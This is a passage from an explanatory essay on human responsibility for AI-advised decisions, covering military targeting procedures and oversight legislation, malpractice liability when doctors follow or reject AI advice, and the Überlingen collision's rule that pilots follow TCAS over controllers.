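- **Legal advice and review.** The rules can specify when a commander must consult a lawyer, and whether an algorithm that has acquired new features needs another legal review.

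For the commander with ten minutes, the most useful of these is probably a limit on the age of the evidence. It might forbid him to act on a recommendation unless someone has compared the building with an image less than 48 hours old. Such a rule would have prevented the strike at Minab if people had obeyed it. Officials there reportedly ignored warnings, so the rule would have worked better if the software had enforced it than if it had been a line in an order.

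Referral upward is harder to get right. It helps if the superior has more information, more time or a lawyer in the room. If the superior sees only the same screen, the commander loses several of his ten minutes and responsibility moves to someone who knows no more than he does. The rule should therefore specify what the superior must add to the decision and what happens if nobody answers. In that case, the Sanremo default of no action without authority, except in self-defence, would be sensible.

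Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but lawyers are still debating whether this covers decision-support systems and whether each update to the underlying model requires a new review. An updated model could be more accurate overall but worse at recognising clinics. The Cove recommends that Australia publish a rule on when a new review is due. As an example of a supplier changing while officers were still working out the doctrine, it cites the US government's termination of Anthropic's federal contract on 27 February 2026, in a dispute over the company's conditions for military use of Claude. A California court granted a preliminary injunction in March, an appeals court in Washington denied the company an emergency stay in April, and in June the White House memorandum ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that want to limit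 how the government uses their AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

### Five draft procedures

While Vestner considers whole operations, The Cove's article considers a single decision to authorise a strike. It imagines an Australian commander who receives a recommendation from an ally's AI model at 2.47 a.m., with a confidence score of 0.94. An intelligence team he has never met spent sixteen hours building the file. He has ninety seconds to decide, including thirty for his legal officer. He asks the legal officer whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own, makes up a question for the ally's team, and authorises the strike. It goes well, but only because the procedure he improvised happened to be a good one.

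The article offers five procedures that units could adapt so that the next commander doesn't have to invent one.

The first rule requires a spoken confirmation. The operator states the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and any warning about the data, and the commander repeats each item before authorising. For urgent targets, the commander instead signs a checklist of the same four items. Both make it hard to mistake a score of 0.64 for 0.94. They don't help a commander who doesn't know how often recommendations scored 0.94 are right, though the operator could easily add that figure if the army had measured it.

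A bias flag marks recommendations that may be unreliable because the origin of the training data is unknown, an ally supplied it, or someone recently updated the model. A flagged strike can still go ahead, but the flag requires fuller documentation and may trigger a review afterwards. In a coalition, a flag for anything an ally supplied might appear on most recommendations, and officers would soon stop noticing it.

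Strikes above a threshold, such as a given estimate of civilian harm, also require approval from a second officer. The unit decides in advance who this officer is and how long they may delay the decision. If two officers work from separate evidence and each independently catches half of all wrong recommendations, together they would catch 75 percent. A second officer who sees the same screen as the first and assumes the first has checked may add almost nothing.

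The legal officer's script has five questions:

1. Can we identify this as a lawful target from our own verification, independently of the AI?
2. Is the attack proportionate, given the estimate of civilian harm?
3. Where do the data come from, and which flags apply?
4. Do Australian rules of engagement authorise the strike, whatever standard the ally's tool reflects?
5. What would you ask if you had ten more seconds?

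The first question is the most valuable of the five because the only honest answer may be no. The fourth would have settled what the commander in the story had to ask. But asking and answering five questions in thirty seconds leaves six seconds for each, which is only enough time to report the result of a finished check. The script therefore works only if the team starts on the questions while still building the file.

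The fifth procedure is a review after each strike that used an AI recommendation. The unit records the model, the score, the evidence of verification and any flag, and a higher headquarters combines the records from many units. The review comes too late to help the people in the building that night, but records from a few hundred strikes could show whether targets scored 0.94 are genuine 94 percent of the time or 70 percent, which no individual commander can find out.

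The article also asks the Australian Defence Department to publish a framework that sets a standard for each combination of targeting phase, tempo and AI role. There are five phases, three tempos and three roles, which makes 45 combinations. The article doesn't propose a standard for any of them, though choosing the standards is the hardest part of the work.

### Kelly's amendment and the Geneva conference

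In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted a measure from Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, in its draft of the 2027 defence bill. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against the bill because of its cost and the administration's conduct of the Iran war.

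The committee's text also draws heavily on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI under rigorous human oversight. According to the Arms Control Association, the combined text would require systems to let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" and to let operators supervise, intervene and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of how systems selected targets, test them in realistic conditions and collect reports of failures and near misses. The text would also prohibit using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

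Kelly's separate bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, is more detailed. It defines ultimate human responsibility as the ability to exercise "informed human agency", which includes understanding the context in which a system operates, being able to stop its use of force and ensuring that it complies with the law. The bill's main duty covers any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as autonomous weapons, so it would apply to an advisory system like Maven. But many of the specific requirements are written for weapons, and only autonomous weapons would need certification before use. Several requirements apply only "when appropriate given system design".

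Two of the bill's provisions matter most when AI advises commanders. The first would require the Pentagon to keep target data, the system's decision logic and the operator's actions in enough detail to review a strike later. Such records could show what Maven displayed about the school at Minab. The second would require the Pentagon to collect reports of AI selecting targets in violation of the rules of engagement, even if nobody attacked those targets. The military could then learn from bad recommendations that commanders reject, many of which may now go unrecorded. The bill would also have the Pentagon model this reporting on aviation safety systems, let operators raise concerns without fear of reprisal, and regularly test whether operators can still identify targets manually.

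None of this is law yet. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the defence bill without commenting on its AI provisions. The House released a version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two chambers had not resolved all their differences. Kelly's language will bind the Pentagon only if it is in the bill that both chambers pass and the president signs.

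International negotiators are further behind. On 21 November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons because the United States and Russia opposed it. The conference instead gave a group of experts two more years to draft a text that may or may not be binding (Jurist reports). The talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, so any agreement would largely not cover AI recommendations that wait for a commander's approval.

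### Secrecy, changing rules and paperwork

Governments have good reason to keep some details of their rules of engagement secret. If an enemy knew that a system needed two sources before it could recommend a school as a target, he might put his headquarters in a school. But the relatives of people killed in a strike can't tell whether the commander followed rules they are not allowed to read. Secrecy also causes trouble inside an armed force. Vestner notes that rules of engagement generally don't reach all ranks, and that soldiers often get a card with a simplified version. An analyst could therefore have to verify a target without seeing the rule that defines verification.

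A government could publish the procedure and keep the thresholds secret. An enemy gains little from learning that an officer must consult a source independent of the AI, that someone keeps a record, or that an officer of a specified rank must approve certain strikes. Knowing how many expected civilian deaths require a general's approval would be more useful to the enemy. Parliamentary committees and inspectors with security clearance could check the thresholds.

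Vestner sees an advantage in rules that change with each mission, since a system that is reliable in the desert may be useless in a city. But a headquarters may relax those rules when it most wants targets. The Israeli officers who described Lavender said their army permitted the most civilian deaths early in the war, when the pressure to strike was greatest. The law of war sets a minimum that no mission can lower, but it requires "everything feasible", which depends on the circumstances, so a hurried army can argue that very little was feasible. A statute or standing directive could add firmer limits, such as one independent source for every building, and require a named officer to sign for any exception.

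The complaint about paperwork is the most serious one for the commander. Of The Cove's five procedures, the spoken confirmation and the flag mostly relay information already in the system, and the review comes after the strike. Only the second authority and the legal officer's opening question can bring in new evidence, and both can be reduced to signing off without checking. An officer who has completed every form may feel more confident in the target than the evidence allows, and his superiors can cite the forms if the target turns out to be a clinic.

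Armies could test which procedures are worth the time they take. The Cove invites units to try one, a script, before their next exercise. An exercise could mix wrong recommendations with sound ones and compare teams that use the script with teams that don't, counting the bad strikes each team approves and the good ones it refuses. If the script made officers refuse good and bad strikes equally often, it would not help them tell the two apart. The rule that made veterinary radiologists answer before seeing the AI's advice had the same weakness.

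## Who is liable when a doctor follows or rejects AI advice?

Patients routinely sue doctors, whereas relatives of people killed in an air strike rarely get the person who approved it into court. If an AI system advised the doctor, courts generally apply the same negligence law as in any other malpractice claim. In both the United States and Germany, the patient has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their injury, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*.

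In the earlier example, the radiologist rejects the software's flag and reports a clear scan, and the man dies of a brain bleed. She clearly owed him a duty of care because she read his scan. Causation is less certain, because his family's claim fails, even if she was careless, if the bleed was already so severe that he would have died whatever she reported. But most of the argument would probably be about breach, or whether she fell below the standard of care.

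Courts traditionally measured the standard of care by custom, so a doctor had to show the skill and knowledge normal among doctors. Some American jurisdictions now ask what a reasonable physician would have done, according to Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* The two tests can lead to different verdicts while a technology is new. If most radiologists ignore AI flags on very small spots, the custom test favours a radiologist who does the same, but a jury applying the newer test could decide that the whole profession should examine those spots more carefully.

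Other legal systems that require proof of fault use a similar test. They usually oblige a doctor to use proper means but not to achieve a good result, and the judge asks what a "reasonably diligent" doctor would have done. *High-reward, high-risk technologies?* points out that people may still need to work out what counts as reasonably diligent use of AI.

Countries also differ in who applies the test. In the United States, a jury of laypeople usually decides after hearing from medical experts hired by each side. German judges normally appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often settles the case.

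### The hospital and the manufacturer

An employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. This is called vicarious liability, and in England it usually means that the hospital pays. But the family must first prove that the radiologist herself was at fault. In the United States, many hospital doctors are independent contractors, which can make it harder to hold the hospital vicariously liable.

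A hospital also owes patients a duty of its own. The man's family could argue that it failed to train its staff on the software, or that it allowed them only ninety seconds for each scan. Either argument might describe what went wrong better than blaming the clinician would, but Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), writing about English law in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, consider a claim against the individual clinician easier to establish because it needs less evidence. Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) notes that older decision-support software has prevented injuries, so a hospital's failure to adopt new tools could eventually count as a harmful decision too.

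In most American states, manufacturers of medical products have a defence called the learned intermediary rule, which courts developed for prescription drugs. A manufacturer must normally warn the people who use its product, but a patient can get a prescription drug only through a doctor, who knows the patient and can weigh the risks. The manufacturer therefore meets its duty by adequately warning the doctor, and the patient can't sue it for failing to warn them directly. Courts have extended the rule to medical devices, and a company that sells diagnostic software to hospitals could try to rely on it.

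Suppose the supplier has told radiologists that its software misses one small bleed in ten. A radiologist then takes a quick look at a scan and clears it because the software flagged nothing, but the patient has a bleed. The supplier can cite its warning in its defense, and the family's lawyer can use the same warning as evidence against the radiologist. The rule doesn't protect the supplier if the warning was inadequate, and it generally doesn't defeat a claim that the software's design was defective.

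It is unclear what an adequate warning about AI would contain. According to HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, developers have to disclose limitations, known failure modes and uncertainty without overstating the risk or making the product less useful. A radiologist can't act on a notice that the software "may make mistakes", and a more detailed notice won't help her if only the hospital's purchasing department reads it.

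Patients who sue developers face further obstacles. American courts have been reluctant to apply product liability to software because it is not tangible. Federal law blocks some state claims over devices that the Food and Drug Administration has cleared. Most states also require the patient to show that a reasonable, safer design was available, which is hard for someone who cannot see how the model works. In England, the main product liability statute dates from 1987 and does not seem to cover software supplied without hardware.

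### Few decisions, and one from Alabama

Courts have decided very few cases about AI advice. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha, who wrote the Stanford brief, reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions on physical injuries involving AI or other software, some of them outside healthcare. In their longer paper, they call the signals from this case law "somewhat faint" (Mello and Guha, 2024). In November 2026, Bettelheim (2026) reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that experts still saw few established precedents in fields like radiology.

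One decision that comes close is *Sampson v. HeartWise*, from the Supreme Court of Alabama in 2023. Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a clinic for heart tests in 2015 because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic sent his measurements to a company called HeartWise, whose software compared them with set protocols and labelled each result normal or abnormal. It labelled his heart ultrasound normal. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film itself before Sampson died. His mother testified that a nurse practitioner had told him he was healthy. He collapsed less than three weeks after that appointment, and a private autopsy found a congenital heart condition.

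His widow sued the company, the clinic and its two doctors for negligence and fraud, and the trial judge ruled against her without a trial. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling on the negligence claim against HeartWise for several reasons. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) attributes this to a licensing agreement that left final medical decisions to doctors. But the court revived the fraud claim against HeartWise, according to Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*. There was substantial evidence that Sampson had relied on what the company said about its program. HeartWise told the court that the program was for screening, not diagnosis, but its brochure promised to spare patients months of experimentation to find the right diagnosis.

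The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and the doctors, but only because the clinic and the doctors had not asked the trial judge to dismiss them. It did not decide whether a careful doctor would have relied on the report. The software applied protocols developed by a heart specialist, so the case offers little guidance on a system that has learned from data and cannot show how it reached its answer.

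### The case for sticking to standard care

Courts have decided few such cases, so lawyers have tried to predict how they would rule. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) describes a hypothetical woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital uses AI to recommend a chemotherapy dose. The AI may recommend the standard dose or a much higher one, and her doctor may accept or reject it. A malpractice claim requires an injury, so the table covers only cases in which the treatment harms her.

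| AI recommends | Doctor's response | Dose the patient gets | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | Standard | Not liable |
| Standard dose | Rejects | Non-standard | Liable |
| Non-standard dose | Accepts | Non-standard | Liable |
| Non-standard dose | Rejects | Standard | Not liable |

If this prediction is right, the doctor risks liability only when she departs from the standard dose, whatever the AI advises. She therefore has a reason to use the software only to confirm what she would have done anyway, as MedTech Dive reports. Patients would lose the benefit of the AI when its unusual advice is right, which may be when it could help them most.

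Price and colleagues did not expect this to last, because AI could become part of the standard of care. According to HealthExec, they thought courts would probably accept reliance on AI as a defence for departing from standard care well before holding doctors liable for rejecting its advice.

### What mock jurors made of the dose

Tobia and colleagues tested the prediction in March 2020 on about 2,000 American adults. Each participant read one version of the cancer case. The standard dose was 900 milligrams every three weeks and the unusual one was 4,500. In every version the chosen dose harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability. The researchers analysed 1,356 answers after removing people who failed comprehension checks and a few others.

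Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and analysed answers from 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults. The table gives the average ratings from both studies.

| AI recommended | Doctor | US, 2020 | US, 2023 | Germany, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Unusual dose | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
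| Standard dose | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

In the 2023 American results, accepting the unusual dose got a slightly higher rating than rejecting it, 5.16 against 5.03, a difference small enough for the researchers to treat the two decisions as equivalent. If jurors cared only about standard care, the second row would instead be about as low as the fourth, and the third about as high as the first. The clearest result was that a doctor did best by accepting standard advice and worst by rejecting it.

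In the American averages for 2023, a doctor gained 0.42 points by following the AI's recommendation, whichever dose it was, and 0.29 points by giving the standard dose, whether or not the AI recommended it. She can get both gains when the AI recommends the standard dose, but only one when it recommends the unusual dose, so her two options then score nearly the same. Participants therefore seem to have given some weight to custom, as Price and colleagues expected, but at least as much to the AI.

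Both effects were much larger in 2020, at 1.22 and 0.68 points. Tacconelli and colleagues describe their study as a successful replication, and the four American ratings are in the same order, but the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. The two teams recruited participants separately and worded the question slightly differently, so these changes don't necessarily mean that Americans came to trust medical AI less.

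The 2023 averages are also all above 4, the middle of the scale, so participants on average leaned towards thinking that a reasonable doctor could have made even the least popular decision. Individual ratings typically differed from the average by about 1.6 points, far more than the averages differed from one another. Accepting standard advice improves a doctor's chances with a jury, but nobody could use these results to predict how one juror would vote.

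Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts appoint doctors as experts. The doctors rated the decisions about two-thirds of a point higher than the Americans did. Their ratings averaged 6.03 for accepting standard advice and 5.31 for rejecting it, though with so few doctors the true gap could be between 0.14 and 1.30 points. They rated accepting the unusual dose about as reasonable as accepting the standard one. This is surprising, since doctors know professional custom best and might have defended it most strongly. But the participants all worked at one of four academic hospitals, and they may have had less specialist and courtroom experience than the experts courts usually appoint.

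### When the AI finds what the radiologist missed

The cancer case concerns a choice between treatments. Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied a situation much closer to the radiologist's and published the results in NEJM AI in 2025. They asked 652 people to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and another 682 to judge one who had missed lung cancer. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. In one, the radiologist worked without AI. In the others, the AI had either missed the abnormality too or found it, and participants either did or did not learn how often the AI was wrong. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the share who sided with the patient, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

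| What participants learned | Missed bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist had rejected the AI's flag, the share of people siding with the patient rose by 17 percentage points in the bleed case and 14 in the cancer case. The effect was much smaller when the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist. The share then fell by 6 points in the bleed case, which could easily be due to chance, and by less than 2 in the cancer case.

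Information about the AI's errors changed many participants' minds about the bleed and fewer about the cancer. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI is magic and "gets everything perfect", so they sympathize more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. That explanation fits the false alarms well, because rejecting a flag looks much less reckless if half of all flags are wrong. The 1 percent figure could instead have led participants to think that the AI was very reliable and that a bleed it had missed must have been hard to see.

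Lawyers could mislead a jury with either figure, because both depend on how common bleeds are. If one scan in 100 shows a bleed, a program that never flags anything will be wrong in only 1 percent of its "clear" results. Suppose another program catches 90 percent of bleeds and wrongly flags 1 percent of healthy scans. About half of its flags will be false alarms if one patient in 100 has a bleed, but only about one in eleven if one patient in ten does. The radiologist's patient had fallen while taking blood thinners, which made a bleed more likely than usual, so the hospital's average false-alarm rate would make her decision look more reasonable than it was.

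### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein's team then tested whether a radiologist could reduce the penalty by changing how she works. They gave 282 people a variation of the bleed case in which the AI correctly flagged a scan but the radiologist saw no bleed. The patient had signs of a stroke, and the medical team gave him a drug that worsened the bleeding and left him with irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, she read it first without the AI and again after seeing the flag, and missed the bleed both times.

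When the radiologist had read the scan once, 106 of 142 participants (75 percent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53 percent) when she had read it twice. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out that the second figure is close to the one for a radiologist who had no AI. Reading twice therefore removed most or all of the penalty. The experiment doesn't show whether participants were impressed by the extra look or by her having formed her own view before seeing the flag, and *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* leaves both explanations open.

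A hospital that adopted double reading for this reason might protect its radiologists without helping its patients. Answering first did not make the veterinary radiologists better at telling good advice from bad, so a radiologist who reads each scan twice could look more careful to a jury and still miss just as many bleeds. She would also need more than ninety seconds per scan.

### Does following the AI protect the doctor?

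Participants in all of these experiments judged doctors more harshly for rejecting AI advice that turned out to be right. It is less clear whether following the AI protects a doctor. Tobia and colleagues concluded that accepting its advice reduces liability, but Bernstein's participants gave the radiologist little credit for agreeing with an AI that was also wrong.

Differences in study design may explain much of this. The chemotherapy experiments had no version without AI, so the gap could reflect protection for the doctor who accepted the advice, a penalty for the one who rejected it, or some of each. Bernstein's experiment included a version without AI, and most of the gap there came from the penalty. The cases also differ. A doctor choosing a dose has to weigh uncertain benefits, and the AI's recommendation is a reason for her choice. A missed bleed looks like a plain mistake once everyone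 knows where it was, and the fact that the AI missed it too may not seem to excuse it.

Price and colleagues expected courts to accept reliance on AI as a defence long before they penalised doctors for ignoring it. Mock jurors already seem to do both. They find an unusual dose easier to excuse when an AI recommended it, and they hold it against a doctor when she rejects correct advice. This gives doctors an incentive to agree with the AI more often than they should. Bernstein worries about defensive medicine, in which doctors order scans and examinations mainly to protect themselves, which costs money and makes patients anxious.

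Jurors also see a biased sample of decisions, because only the rejections that went wrong reach a court. A patient has no reason to sue a radiologist who correctly rejects a false alarm, since she has spared him needless worry and perhaps the loss of a drug he needs. These experiments had the same bias. Every doctor who rejected the AI's advice had rejected good advice, so participants never had to consider how often the doctor's judgment had been better than the software's.

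A doctor's risk of liability also depends on how likely each choice is to harm the patient. Suppose that following the AI's advice harms 10 patients in 1,000, 30 percent of whom win a claim, while overriding it harms 4 in 1,000, 50 percent of whom win. Following the advice would then lead to three successful claims and overriding it to two, even though jurors are harder on doctors who override. Both research teams that used the chemotherapy case note that their results describe the risk of liability only after harm has occurred.

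The penalty could be larger or smaller in real trials than in these experiments. Participants read a short description, usually online and alone, and did not hear medical experts disagree about whether the bleed was visible. Good evidence that most radiologists would have missed it might outweigh the AI's flag. Jurors also decide together, which could magnify a modest difference in individual opinions. Among twelve-person juries drawn at random from Bernstein's participants, 56 percent would start with at least seven members on the patient's side if there was no AI, and 92 percent would if the radiologist had rejected a correct flag. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but jurors' attitudes would affect those cases too, because lawyers negotiate with the likely verdict in mind.

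### Doctors as liability sinks

These results make it more worrying that doctors may absorb the blame for errors they could not control. Lawton and colleagues call a doctor in this position a "liability sink", after the heat sink that draws unwanted heat away from a machine. The idea is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, but they explain in more detail why the law tends to put doctors in this position.

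Their example is a system that recommends whether a patient with diabetes should start insulin. The doctor may not know which patients the developers used to train it, or that it is less accurate for some ethnic groups. She can accept the recommendation or replace it with her own decision, but she can't examine the reasoning behind it. NHS guidance in England requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision and warns that they may be legally accountable for it. If the patient comes to harm, the patient's lawyer has to choose whom to sue. Suing the developer means finding and proving a defect in an opaque product, at great expense. It is simpler to sue the doctor, whose employer can afford to pay.

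The doctor could ask the developer to contribute to the damages, but she would have to prove that the developer was also liable. The developer's contract with the hospital may also rule out such a claim. Lawton and colleagues expect many clinicians to respond by switching the software off. They add that clinicians involved in a serious error can suffer depression or post-traumatic stress, and that a mistake is harder to learn from if nobody can explain how the machine made it.

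The claim needs qualification where an employer pays the damages. An English hospital doctor may lose no money, so her burden is mostly the finding of fault, its effect on her career and the distress. But a finding against her can also hide the hospital's part in the error. If the court concludes that she misread a scan, it may never consider the schedule that gave her ninety seconds to read it.

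Doctors seem to expect the blame. One psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* said that "it's still going to be the doctor" even when an AI system was involved, because the doctor is supposed to oversee it. In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins similarly wrote that responsibility "unduly shifts" to the human operator because people see that person as controlling the technology, and that people consistently regarded physicians as more liable than the AI's vendor, the health system or regulators.

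The main reply is that professionals choose whether to rely on a tool. Doctors have always used sources they can't fully inspect, such as laboratory results and machines that interpret heart traces, and part of their training is learning how far to trust them. A doctor who doesn't understand an AI's recommendation can decide on other grounds. If she follows it anyway, she has made a professional judgment, and it seems fair to expect her to defend it. Doctors' organisations also insist that doctors have the final say. The American Medical Association says it adopted policies in June 2026 that would keep AI under physicians' oversight.

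This reply works well when the doctor had a practical way to check. The radiologist could have looked again at the marked spot, and if the bleed was visible there, she can't blame the software. The reply is much weaker when the error lay in something the doctor had no access to. AI might recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may be unable to verify what information it used. A triage system can misjudge how ill a patient is without the doctor knowing, in which case she can't be said to have chosen to rely on its judgment.

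Ignoring the tool also carries legal risk. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst after an AI tool has flagged it as probably cancerous. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary and harmful procedure. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right. Once the hospital has switched the software on, a lawyer can later show the flag to a jury, even if she never wanted it.

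A doctor's employer may not have given her a choice about using an AI product. In November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect physicians who use AI products as intended, and for hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible when they require doctors to use a particular product and it causes a harmful error. This position can be compatible with the AMA's demand for physician oversight if doctors remain liable for their own careless judgments and escape liability only for faults they could not have found.

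In principle, the standard of care in negligence law takes account of how much time a doctor had and what she could have known about the software. A radiologist does not breach her duty by missing something that no careful colleague would have caught in the ninety seconds she had. But to defend herself on that ground, she needs evidence about her schedule and the software's error rate, and the hospital and the supplier hold most of it.

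## Whose judgment should prevail when the person and the AI disagree?

A radiologist may have to defend her decision in court whether she followed the software's flag or rejected it. If a rule establishes beforehand whose judgment prevails, she knows what to do, and part of the argument about blame is settled before anyone is hurt. The rule can give priority to the machine, bring in a second person, reserve certain decisions for people, or leave one person in command throughout. Pilots have worked under the first and strictest of these rules since a collision in which a crew followed a person's instruction instead of the machine's.

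### The collision over Überlingen

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were flying at the same height on crossing paths over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system. When two aircraft with TCAS get too close, their systems coordinate to issue instructions called resolution advisories, telling one crew to climb and the other to descend.

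*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU), gives the sequence to the second. A controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds after he began speaking, TCAS issued an advisory to climb. The copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed this out, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction and told them the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. The Boeing's crew had meanwhile obeyed their own advisory to descend. The aircraft collided about 1,100 feet below their original height, killing all 71 people on board.

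The controller's instruction would probably have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. He did not know that TCAS had told the Boeing's crew to descend. He was covering two desks while his colleague rested, his telephone lines had been down, and maintenance had switched off a visual warning on his screen. The crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision, but he did not hear the report.

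The Tupolev's crew did not have a clear rule to follow either. Their operations manual gave controllers the highest priority in avoiding collisions, but their rules also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory. In 1997, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, had circulated training objectives under which pilots should follow the advisory if it conflicted with a controller's instruction, but not every manual included this rule. ICAO (2002) reminded governments of it after the accident. A similar conflict had led to a near-collision over Japan in January 2001 that injured passengers and crew.

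### When the machine prevails

The revised procedures in ICAO's *Operation of ACAS Equipment* (2003) remove most of the doubt. Pilots must respond to a resolution advisory (RA) immediately, "unless doing so would jeopardize the safety of the aeroplane". They must "follow the RA even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction, and must "not manoeuvre in the opposite sense to an RA".

The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* sets a matching rule for the controller. Once a pilot reports an advisory or leaves the assigned path to follow one, the controller "ceases to be responsible for providing separation" between that aircraft and any others the manoeuvre affects. The controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The controller becomes responsible again after acknowledging the crew's report that they have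 resumed their clearance or are resuming it. If the controller gives them a new clearance instead, the crew must acknowledge that too.

Captains keep some discretion. Stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings take precedence over TCAS, and under the procedures the captain has "full authority" to choose the best way to avoid a collision. But according to the procedures, an aircraft the pilot can see may not be the one that set off the advisory, so seeing one is a poor reason to disobey it.

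The rule suits collision avoidance for several reasons. TCAS has a narrow task, and regulators certify the equipment for it. According to SKYbrary's *ACAS*, the system's altitude data are more accurate than the controller's radar, and it reassesses its advice every second. The crew has perhaps half a minute, which is too short for a discussion. Above all, the advisories come in pairs, one for each aircraft, so following one is safest when the other crew does too. If one pilot ignores an advisory, the other can follow correct advice into a collision.

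A brain scan differs on the last two points. The radiologist usually has time to ask a colleague, and nobody else is acting on the assumption that she will accept the software's flag. The software's accuracy might still justify giving it priority if it outperformed her by as much as Microsoft's system outperformed the doctors in its study, but that would have to be tested for each kind of scan.

Hospitals could borrow the time limit from the aviation rule, which gives TCAS priority only until the conflict is over. Staff could treat a bleed flagged by the AI as real until a second radiologist has read the scan. The patient might miss a dose of his blood thinner, but he would not go home with an untreated bleed.

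### Who answered for Überlingen

If pilots must follow the machine and the controller is released from his duty, the people who make, certify and explain the machine bear more responsibility. The Überlingen cases arose before ICAO clarified its procedures, but one of them depended on whether the makers had told pilots which instruction took priority.

Relatives of 30 victims sued Honeywell and ACSS, the American makers of TCAS, in Barcelona. Starrantino and Finocchiaro (2012), in *The Überlingen Case*, report that the first court found fault with the pilot's guide because it did not clearly state that TCAS advisories took priority over controllers' instructions. Spain's Supreme Court confirmed in *Sentencia 649/2014* (Tribunal Supremo, 2015) that the makers were liable for inadequate instructions. It excused them for the approved design, which they could not change without the aviation authorities'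 permission. It also halved the damages ACSS owed, because Swiss air traffic control had contributed to the accident and Arizona, where ACSS was based, divides liability in proportion to fault.

In 2007 a Swiss criminal court convicted three managers at Skyguide, the controllers' employer, and the leader of the maintenance project. It acquitted four other employees, including the controller who had been on a break, according to SKYbrary's *B752/T154, Skyguide, Uberlingen Germany, 2002*. The managers received suspended one-year sentences. The judge said that leaving one controller in charge of the whole centre at night violated safety principles (DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty*, 2007). In 2004, a man who had lost his family in the crash had killed the controller who was on duty when it happened.

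### Calling in another doctor

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a rule for diagnosis that gives priority to neither the doctor nor the AI. The doctor in charge first makes her own diagnosis, and an AI then makes one from the same evidence. If they agree, nothing more is required. If the AI contradicts her, the conflict counts as a "disagreement requiring a second opinion of another physician".

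Kempt and Nagel start with a disagreement between two doctors. If both are equally qualified and have the same evidence, each should become less sure of her own view. They can settle the matter by exchanging reasons, and one may persuade the other. An AI system can't be persuaded in this way. Kempt and Nagel think this leaves the doctor in charge unable to confirm the AI's answer by questioning it, but also unable to dismiss it responsibly. Bringing in a second doctor makes it possible to exchange reasons again.

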